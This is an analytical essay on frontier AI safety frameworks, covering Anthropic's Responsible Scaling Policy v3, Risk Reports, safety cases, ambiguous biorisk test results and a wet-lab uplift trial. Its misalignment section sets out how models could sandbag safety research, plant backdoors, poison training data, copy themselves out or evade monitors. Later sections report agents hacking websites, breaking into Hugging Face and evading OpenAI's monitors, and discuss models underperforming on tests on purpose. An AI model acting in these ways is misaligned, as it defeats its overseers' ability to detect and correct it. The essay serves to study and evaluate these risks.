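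These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to meeting them if other developers do not, because it thinks that a careful company that paused alone might leave the least careful ones in the lead. Some of its own plans, listed in a separate column, are weaker. For novel weapons, it recommends protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, with security at roughly level four on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones, called ASL-3, to a wider range of uses. A model that crosses this threshold therefore does not automatically have to wait for the recommended protection, but Anthropic has to discuss in a Risk Report whether the model has crossed it and, where relevant, whether Anthropic believes it is meeting the standard.

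Anthropic's policy does not define "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that "the central principle is trust", because the policy relies on flexible arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time.

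Judgement also enters through the wording of the thresholds. In Anthropic's version 3.0, in February, the threshold for novel weapons covered significant help to attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, if the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered only models that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, for weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The newer wording gives evaluators a more definite question, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that helps a team that already has its specialists, for instance by making their work much faster.

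### What a Risk Report must contain

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports covers the company's publicly available models, plus any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The information can be up to thirty days old when the report comes out.

The report has to include:

- how Anthropic chose which catastrophic threats to assess, and what those threats are;
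- evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, including test results;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed the relevant thresholds;
- an assessment of overall risk;
- a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether the benefits justify the risks and why;
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risks;
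- a review of what has changed since the last report, including lapses in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally and missed safety goals.

If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its marginal contribution is smaller, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. In the invented example above, this would mean publishing both the 1 in 20,000 and the 1 in 200,000 figures.

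A Risk Report can therefore contain all four judgements, but each depends on the facts that go into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap of about eleven months (May 2025 to April 2026) in the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap and revised its February verdict from "very low" risk to "low". The experts who judged the residual risk in February could have reasoned well from the safeguards they believed were in place and still reached the wrong answer.

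### Safety cases and unstructured opinion

In a safety case, the developer has to show how the evidence leads to the conclusion that a model is safe. An expert who reads all the evidence and says only that the model seems safe may be right, but anyone who disagrees has little to work with. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular context. Because the claim is limited to that context, a safety case for a model behind filters would not cover releasing its weights for free download.

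For the invented model, the main claim might be that a release with filters and monitoring will raise the yearly chance of an attack by less than 1 in 10,000. Narrower claims would support it: the filters stop most dangerous requests, monitoring catches people who keep trying, and most of those who do get an answer cannot follow it successfully in a laboratory. Each claim would have its own evidence, such as how many hours skilled testers needed to get past the filters. A critic could accept the evidence on filters but reject the evidence on monitoring, and work out how much that changes the conclusion.

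The structure also shows how much depends on each claim. Suppose an argument has three claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all three, the argument has a 73% chance of holding (0.9³). If each claim describes a separate layer of protection and any one layer is enough, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% (0.1³). But layers often share weaknesses. If the filter and the monitor are similar models, the same trick may get past both, and the chance of failure could be much closer to 10%.

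OpenAI's framework already lists claims that a company could use in such arguments. To address misuse, the company might claim, for example, that malicious users cannot get past the model's refusals or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, the company might claim that the model cannot act on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, or that people and other AI systems will catch harmful actions in time.

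A written structure also makes a reviewer's work easier. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February report, METR graded the claims separately on their rigour, the information behind them and whether it agreed with them. A reviewer cannot do that with a general statement that a model is safe. Still, the company chooses the claims, and a clear argument can leave out an important danger or rest on a poor estimate.

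In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A developer in the middle of a training run also has to make an argument about an unfinished model, whereas an engineer can usually say what an aircraft part is supposed to do and how it fails.

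### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic has been developing a structured argument about misalignment since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the models' alignment. In April Anthropic called the risk from a newer model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating had risen to "low", but these verbal ratings don't show the size of the increase.

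The August argument concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

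Anthropic lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep a rogue copy running inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

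The argument divides the misalignment that might follow these pathways into known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive (present across many kinds of input), and unknown severe misalignment that depends on context. For each, the risk is

*R = P × H × U,*

where P is the chance that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic adds up the three results and deals separately with other pathways and with misalignment that somebody has engineered on purpose.

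The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on eight numbered claims about its inputs. The last column of the table below gives evidence that would overturn each claim.

| Claim | Main support | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | They do badly in tests of hidden reasoning, disguised actions and selective misbehaviour | A model that completes a sabotage task without anyone noticing, or that did badly in those tests on purpose |
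| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The known cases have not been catastrophic, and the models mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task | A familiar kind of misbehaviour that causes severe damage, or signs that separate incidents served a common goal |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Similar earlier models showed no sign of it, and it would probably appear in training, tests or use | Severe misalignment in a model that had passed the same checks |
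| 4. Severe misalignment that is unknown and depends on context carries low expected harm (Anthropic is less confident of this than of Claim 3) | Mostly experience with earlier models | A situation missing from the tests, such as certainty that nobody is watching, in which a model turns to sabotage |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | A model would probably have to try many times, and staff would catch it at least once | A long run of serious attempts that staff missed |
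| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | The model would probably lack the covert skills to escape all oversight | An exercise in which staff fail to stop a model that colleagues have deliberately made misaligned |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Staff looked for other serious pathways and believe the eight cover them | Severe harm, or a near miss, by another route |
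| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low | Planting it without detection would be hard, and few people would want a catastrophe | A planted flaw that passed through training and testing unnoticed |

Anthropic attaches no numbers to phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so readers can interpret them differently. For example, Anthropic doesn't argue that the harm from pervasive misalignment would be small, so its case there depends on Claims 3 and 6. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance of preventing the harm. The chance that the misalignment exists and the harm isn't prevented is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. With 5% and 50%, which also seem to be reasonable readings, it is 2.5%.

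Much more depends on Claim 1. Anthropic says that if it is false, many of the other claims fail too, because a clean record is much less informative when a model can hide its misbehaviour. Suppose that if Claim 1 is false, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 20% and the chance of preventing the harm is also 20%. The chance of unchecked misalignment is then 16%. If Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being false, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 2.3%. Roughly 70% of that comes from the unlikely case in which the models have strong covert capabilities. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, better evidence for Claim 1 would be worth more than further evidence that depends on it.

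That evidence is hard to get. Mowshowitz reviewed the argument in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he points out that its support comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. Claim 1 may also become less true as models improve. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, which is a reason to repeat the tests often, but Astra was following researchers' instructions, so this does not refute Anthropic's claim about its own models.

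Claim 5 depends on a model making repeated attempts, many of them happening where Anthropic monitors, and staff noticing at least one and responding in time. Repetition can make weak monitoring quite effective. If staff have a 5% chance of noticing each of fifty independent attempts, they have a 92% chance of noticing at least one. But repetition does not help if all fifty fall in a monitoring blind spot, and some disasters might take only one attempt.

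Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. He cites tests in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Claim 5 is mainly about how staff use models inside the company, where monitoring may differ, so a failure in testing does not refute it. But the failure does make "likely" harder to accept without direct evidence that the monitoring works.

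He rejects Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment is still unknown, the company's checks have already failed to find it, and he thinks they are then unlikely to prevent the harm. In the formula, U has to describe how well safeguards work when the misalignment exists, which may be much worse than usual. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" allows for some of this, but perhaps not enough.

Claim 7 has a different weakness, because nobody can list the dangers they have failed to imagine. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz argues that much of the harm in the events around the break-in, including corruption of OpenAI's training process, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, whereas Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm. Those events suggest that the eight pathways may be too narrow, though they do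 not show that a catastrophe is likely.

Anthropic concluded from its claims about the eight pathways that this part of the risk was very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless rated the overall risk "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said that the arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz objects that Claim 8 already puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He seems right if the words mean the same thing throughout. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but nobody has defined where "low" ends, so he and Anthropic could agree on every probability and still choose different words.

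### A scale from rules to judgement

Most frameworks combine rules and judgement. They differ in how much the company decides in advance and how much it leaves to people who have seen the evidence.

The proposal by Campos and colleagues relies mostly on rules, although experts would have to choose its numbers. Among Anthropic's policies, the first was the most similar to this proposal, with its fixed buffer, testing schedule and lists of safeguards. Version 2.2 relied more on judgement because staff had to argue that a model was below a threshold, but it still specified what would happen if they could not.

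OpenAI's current framework is roughly midway between fixed thresholds and holistic judgement. Experts interpret the scores and decide whether a model has reached the High level. If they decide it has, OpenAI cannot release the model unless they also judge its safeguards sufficient. Google DeepMind leaves somewhat more to judgement, because its critical level for weapons refers to expected harm without giving a number, and because the company can revise an alert threshold after a model reaches it.

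Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is closest to the judgement end of the range. It still has thresholds, and the one for automated research includes numbers. But the recommended response to crossing a threshold is an argument whose strength people have to assess, and Anthropic does not commit to following that recommendation if other developers do not. The firmest rules are about procedure, such as how often to publish a Risk Report and what to put in it.

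OpenAI may move along the scale too. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was coming. If that version makes a safety case a firm requirement for continuing training, OpenAI's staff will still have to judge whether the argument is good enough.

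## Why test results stopped settling the question

One of Anthropic's reasons for relying more on judgement concerns measurement. When it announced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had clearly approached some of the thresholds, but that it was very unsure whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biological risk as the example. The argument has three steps:

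1. Models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low.
2. Passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high.
3. Studies that could provide better evidence take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The first two steps are compatible because ruling out a capability takes different evidence from showing that a model has it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They give it a written virology exam that 99% of models with that ability would pass, but so would 80% of models without it, since they have learned from the same textbooks. A fail would lower the evaluators' estimate to about 1%, while a pass would raise it only to about 24%. The exam was therefore very useful while models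 were failing it, but evaluators learn almost nothing from it now that models pass.

To show that a model is dangerous, evaluators would need a test that harmless models fail. The obvious test, having someone try to make a weapon with the model's help, would be highly unethical, as *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* points out. Evaluators therefore test parts of the process, or harmless tasks that resemble it. Anthropic also does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill of turning theory into working experiments.

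Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because a model can break into a real system in a sealed environment. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the dangerous level of capability was better defined for cyberattacks than it would be for biology, and that experts could watch models pass milestones on the way to it. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities in less than four weeks.

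### The precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, without having established that the model needed them. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for helping novices with weapons not to need them, but it had improved on related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare the safeguards for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not it had found them necessary by then. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, so staff could not rule out that it needed the stricter standard.

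That was enough under Anthropic's policy, because the higher standard also covered models in doubt, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains.

In the most realistic of Anthropic's tests, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times.

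Opus 4's figure fell short of 2.8 times the control score, but that threshold equals a score of 70%, which was within the 13-point margin of error Anthropic gave for the result, so the test could not show which side of the threshold the model was on. Other evidence was mixed too. Every plan contained critical failures, but some outside red-teamers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Scores with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, were only 1.7 times the control score, and Anthropic left that model under the older safeguards.

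In this case, judgement made Anthropic more cautious than a rule based on the 2.8 mark would have. Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might withdraw the stricter safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

Sixteen months later, Anthropic had still not resolved the question, even for much stronger models. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it was treating Mythos 5.1 as though it did. It added that once the relevant safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had already stopped repeating the planning exercise on every leading model. Its February report gives the Opus 4 result because staff had not run the exercise on Opus 4.6.

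OpenAI took a similar precaution in 2025. In June it said it expected its next generation of models to reach a "high-risk classification" under its framework, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. When it released ChatGPT agent in July, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

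Google DeepMind's alert threshold lets the company report a warning without treating the model as dangerous. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in Google's assessment, not the critical level. Anthropic and OpenAI assumed the worse case when they were unsure about biology, whereas Google DeepMind has to judge how far above the alert threshold a model can go before it reaches the critical level.

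### What happened in the laboratory

Anthropic said in February that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people handle real biological materials, and that the results were still ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but the description fits one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the same month. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund that trial, and Anthropic staff helped design and run it.

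The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups first had four hours of training in using such models.

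Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together resembled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

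| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimated success on a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

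The interval on the main measure is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but only nine people finished in total. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than four times as many as this trial had.

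There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI grew their cells successfully about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The pooled estimate of 1.42 also suggests some benefit, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

For tasks done entirely on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by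 watching. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in practice, but they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial was also out of date by the time its results appeared. It began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and had Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last week. The researchers published the results nearly eight months after the start, when Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.6.

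A slow trial can show that models have become dangerous, but a company cannot use it to keep ruling danger out. If novices with the models of mid-2025 had succeeded far more often, that would have been reason enough to worry about the models of 2026 without a second trial. But a finding that the older models helped only modestly is weak evidence that the newer ones are safe.

Even after a larger and faster trial, developers would have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that all the published thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and that developers have to judge what those words mean. If Hong and colleagues had established that models make success exactly 1.42 times as likely, developers would still have to decide whether that was "significant".

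### Why scores can mislead

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates those that worry evaluators from those that don't. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. By February, all of Anthropic's models had scored above the expert average, including those the company considered safe enough for its older safeguards.

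Scores can still show a trend after that, but the trend is not always reliable. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. Tests of AI research ability have a similar problem, and Anthropic now asks its own researchers what a model can do.

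A low score is not always reassuring either. In another test, models try to design DNA fragments that can get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. But the automatic grader may reject working designs and accept faulty ones, so Anthropic has little confidence in the result and plans to drop the test.

Evaluators who are bad at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, will underestimate the model. Refusals, for example, lowered the finished Mythos 5.1's scores on several weapons-related tests, so Anthropic used an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

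Test results also depend on the resources that evaluators give a model. In one test of Mythos 5.1, models and human specialists designed RNA sequences. The humans were to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that models process), worth about $50. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the humans had two to ten times the resources, and suggests giving the model more or publishing how its score changes with its budget. A score that stopped rising as the budget grew would suggest that the model had reached its limit. The review still agrees with Anthropic that the model probably had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

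The wet-lab trial has a different elicitation problem. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The threshold concerns novices, so their difficulty in getting good answers is part of what the trial should measure. But an attacker with a year to practise might learn to get much better answers than someone with four hours of training.

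A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, or behave better than it otherwise would. In February, Anthropic warned that more capable models might be better able to subvert its evaluations. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models. A model would need such capabilities to hide what it can do, so evaluators have more reason to question a low score as those capabilities improve. The report does not show that Mythos 5.1 recognised any biology test or hid its skills, and Anthropic did not think the increase raised overall risk.

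Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance both lower a model's scores, so they weaken the case that a model is safe but not the value of a high score as evidence of ability. This is one reason to put the burden of proof on a company that wants to rule out a capability.

### When "cannot rule out" is enough

A company does not need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are cheap. Let *p* be the chance that it has, *L* the harm to expect if it has and the company does nothing, *f* the fraction of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including any legitimate work they block. Judged by expected cost, the company should apply them when

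*p > C / (f × L).*

Suppose the harm is 1,000 units and the safeguards would prevent 80% of it. If they cost 8 units, the company should apply them whenever the chance of the harm is above 1%. If they cost 240, the chance has to be above 30%. Now suppose the company's experts estimate the chance at between 10% and 50%. They would all apply the safeguards at a cost of 8 units, but at 240 the decision depends on which expert is right, and they cannot determine that from the available tests.

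Anthropic expected the classifiers in its Opus 4 safeguards to add only a moderate amount of computation and to block legitimate requests in a narrow range of cases. In February 2026, it described the cost to the company as reasonable. The burden on users has since become more visible. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" would send users of Fable 5 to an older, weaker model.

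A single company may be unable to obtain stronger safeguards, however much it spends. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". If a company has to meet such a standard whenever it cannot rule out a capability, its uncertainty could stop it from releasing a model.

This may help explain why Anthropic treats its two biological thresholds differently. For known weapons, it is unsure whether its models have crossed the threshold and acts as though they have. For novel weapons, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted access to some biological research capabilities anyway.

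Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 still had few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and a habit of making mistakes that only experts would catch. But some evidence pointed the other way. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably distinguish the work of AI-assisted specialists from that of AI-assisted generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise is relevant because the threshold concerns replacing specialists, but it is weak evidence because only five biologists took part and they worked on a defence rather than a weapon.

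Acting as a precaution has two further weaknesses. A company that stops asking whether its model is dangerous depends entirely on its safeguards, which may not be running. For example, The Next Web reported that the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers affected 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models. A precaution also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to act, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for action.

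### Whether ambiguity justifies discretion

A critic could accept everything above and still argue that unclear evidence is a reason for better tests, wider safety buffers or holding back by default, rather than for giving the company more freedom.

Better tests would help. Future trials could recruit more people and track progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did, instead of counting only the few who finish. A laboratory that ran trials continuously might also shorten the delay. But these improvements would not help a company decide what to do with the model it has now, and no ethical test could include every step through to a finished weapon.

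To choose how wide a buffer should be, evaluators need to know how test scores relate to the ability they care about, and they don't know this for biological weapons. Widening the buffer by lowering the warning level also makes no difference once every leading model is already above that level. A buffer could still be useful below the threshold for novel weapons, which models have not clearly reached.

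*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* similarly proposes that companies commit in advance to intermediate triggers based on things they can measure, such as how long a task takes people with AI or how often a human has to correct the model. It argues that thresholds defined by a finished weapon make it easy to conclude that a model has not crossed them, because a company can always point to one missing or uncertain step. With intermediate triggers, companies would have to explain why evidence of progress did not call for more protection.

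The wet-lab trial shows both the appeal and the difficulty of setting triggers in advance. A trigger based on completing the core tasks would not have been met. One based on how quickly people grew cells might have been, since those with AI took about six days less. Somebody would have had to decide beforehand which result mattered, and could have chosen badly. But outsiders could have seen the choice and checked whether the company kept to it, which they cannot do when a company decides what counts as worrying after seeing the results.

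The most direct way to handle ambiguous test results is to hold back by default. Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if a model reached a test threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also set a default, treating a model as over the threshold if there was doubt. People still had to judge the evidence, but both rules covered what should happen if they remained unsure.

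The objection therefore seems right about the measurement argument taken alone. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to have people weigh several kinds of evidence, but not to let a company decide afterwards what it must do about its own uncertainty. Anthropic also argued that the political climate was opposed to regulation and that some safeguards would be very hard for one company to provide on its own.

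## Competition, incentives and the weakening of advance commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 dropped that wording in February 2026. The old policy required the company to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, whereas the new one allows it to proceed and explain its reasons in a Risk Report.

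Anthropic and its defenders justified this change by arguing that pausing alone would not make the world safer, that the prospect of a pause gave the company a reason to underestimate its own models, and that no single company could provide some of the promised safeguards. Ambiguous test results do not explain the change, because staff already had a rule to follow when they were unsure.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity, defends the rewrite at length.

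### How binding the promise was

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, if it became able to build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements. But the policy always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) traces it through the versions.

| Version | Starting point | When Anthropic could depart from it |
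|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The required safeguards, or a pause | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | The required safeguards, or a pause | If another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Roughly the safeguards already in place | Anthropic would add stronger ones if other companies did, or if it had a clear lead |

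Anthropic justified the second clause by arguing that its own models would add little to the risk in such a case. If it used the clause, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's original proposal and his own 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment both suggested an escape clause. He regrets that people came to see the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company is responsible for that impression.

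Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. He now says he was describing those conditions, not promising that they would never change. Even a hostile article from May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, said that the company "commits to not releasing" a model it finds too risky until it has sufficient protections.

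The escape clause gives Karnofsky's argument only limited support. Under version 2, it applied only if another developer had reached the threshold first or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to get there first, even if the extra risk is not small. Version 3 therefore loosened the existing condition as well as drawing attention to it. However, Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so people who thought the promise was permanent were relying more on what employees said than on the policy's text. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that the early text and many staff statements gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thinks made sense.

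Mowshowitz says Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. But he is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had a model to release under the new policy. Habryka also thinks Anthropic should answer for breaking a promise, although he considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Williams and Freund are less worried about the lost commitment than some others, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause.

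### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main justification is that the danger from AI is a collective-action problem. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, that a developer pausing alone gives up its lead, and that a careful developer loses its influence over the others if it falls behind.

The first premise is true, but it matters more for some dangers than for others. If a rival gives away a model that helps people make biological weapons, a careful company that holds back a similar one prevents little harm. But if the company's own model might sabotage its safety research, a rival's carelessness does not make that any less likely. The company could reply that a rival will soon build an equally dangerous model, so holding back would only delay the catastrophe. The strength of that reply depends on how far behind the rival is and what people could do with the extra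 time.

Anthropic made the second premise explicit in June 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Karnofsky goes further and rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

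Williams and Freund raise the usual objection that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments to solve the collective-action problem. Karnofsky replies that the warning would probably come too early. A company following the old policy would have to pause as soon as it could no longer show that the risk was low, which might be long before it could convince anyone that the risk was high, so outsiders would think it was raising a false alarm. He also thinks that the leading company is the most credible one to propose ending the race, so a company that has fallen behind would find it harder to persuade others to stop.

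On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it might extend the delay in January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

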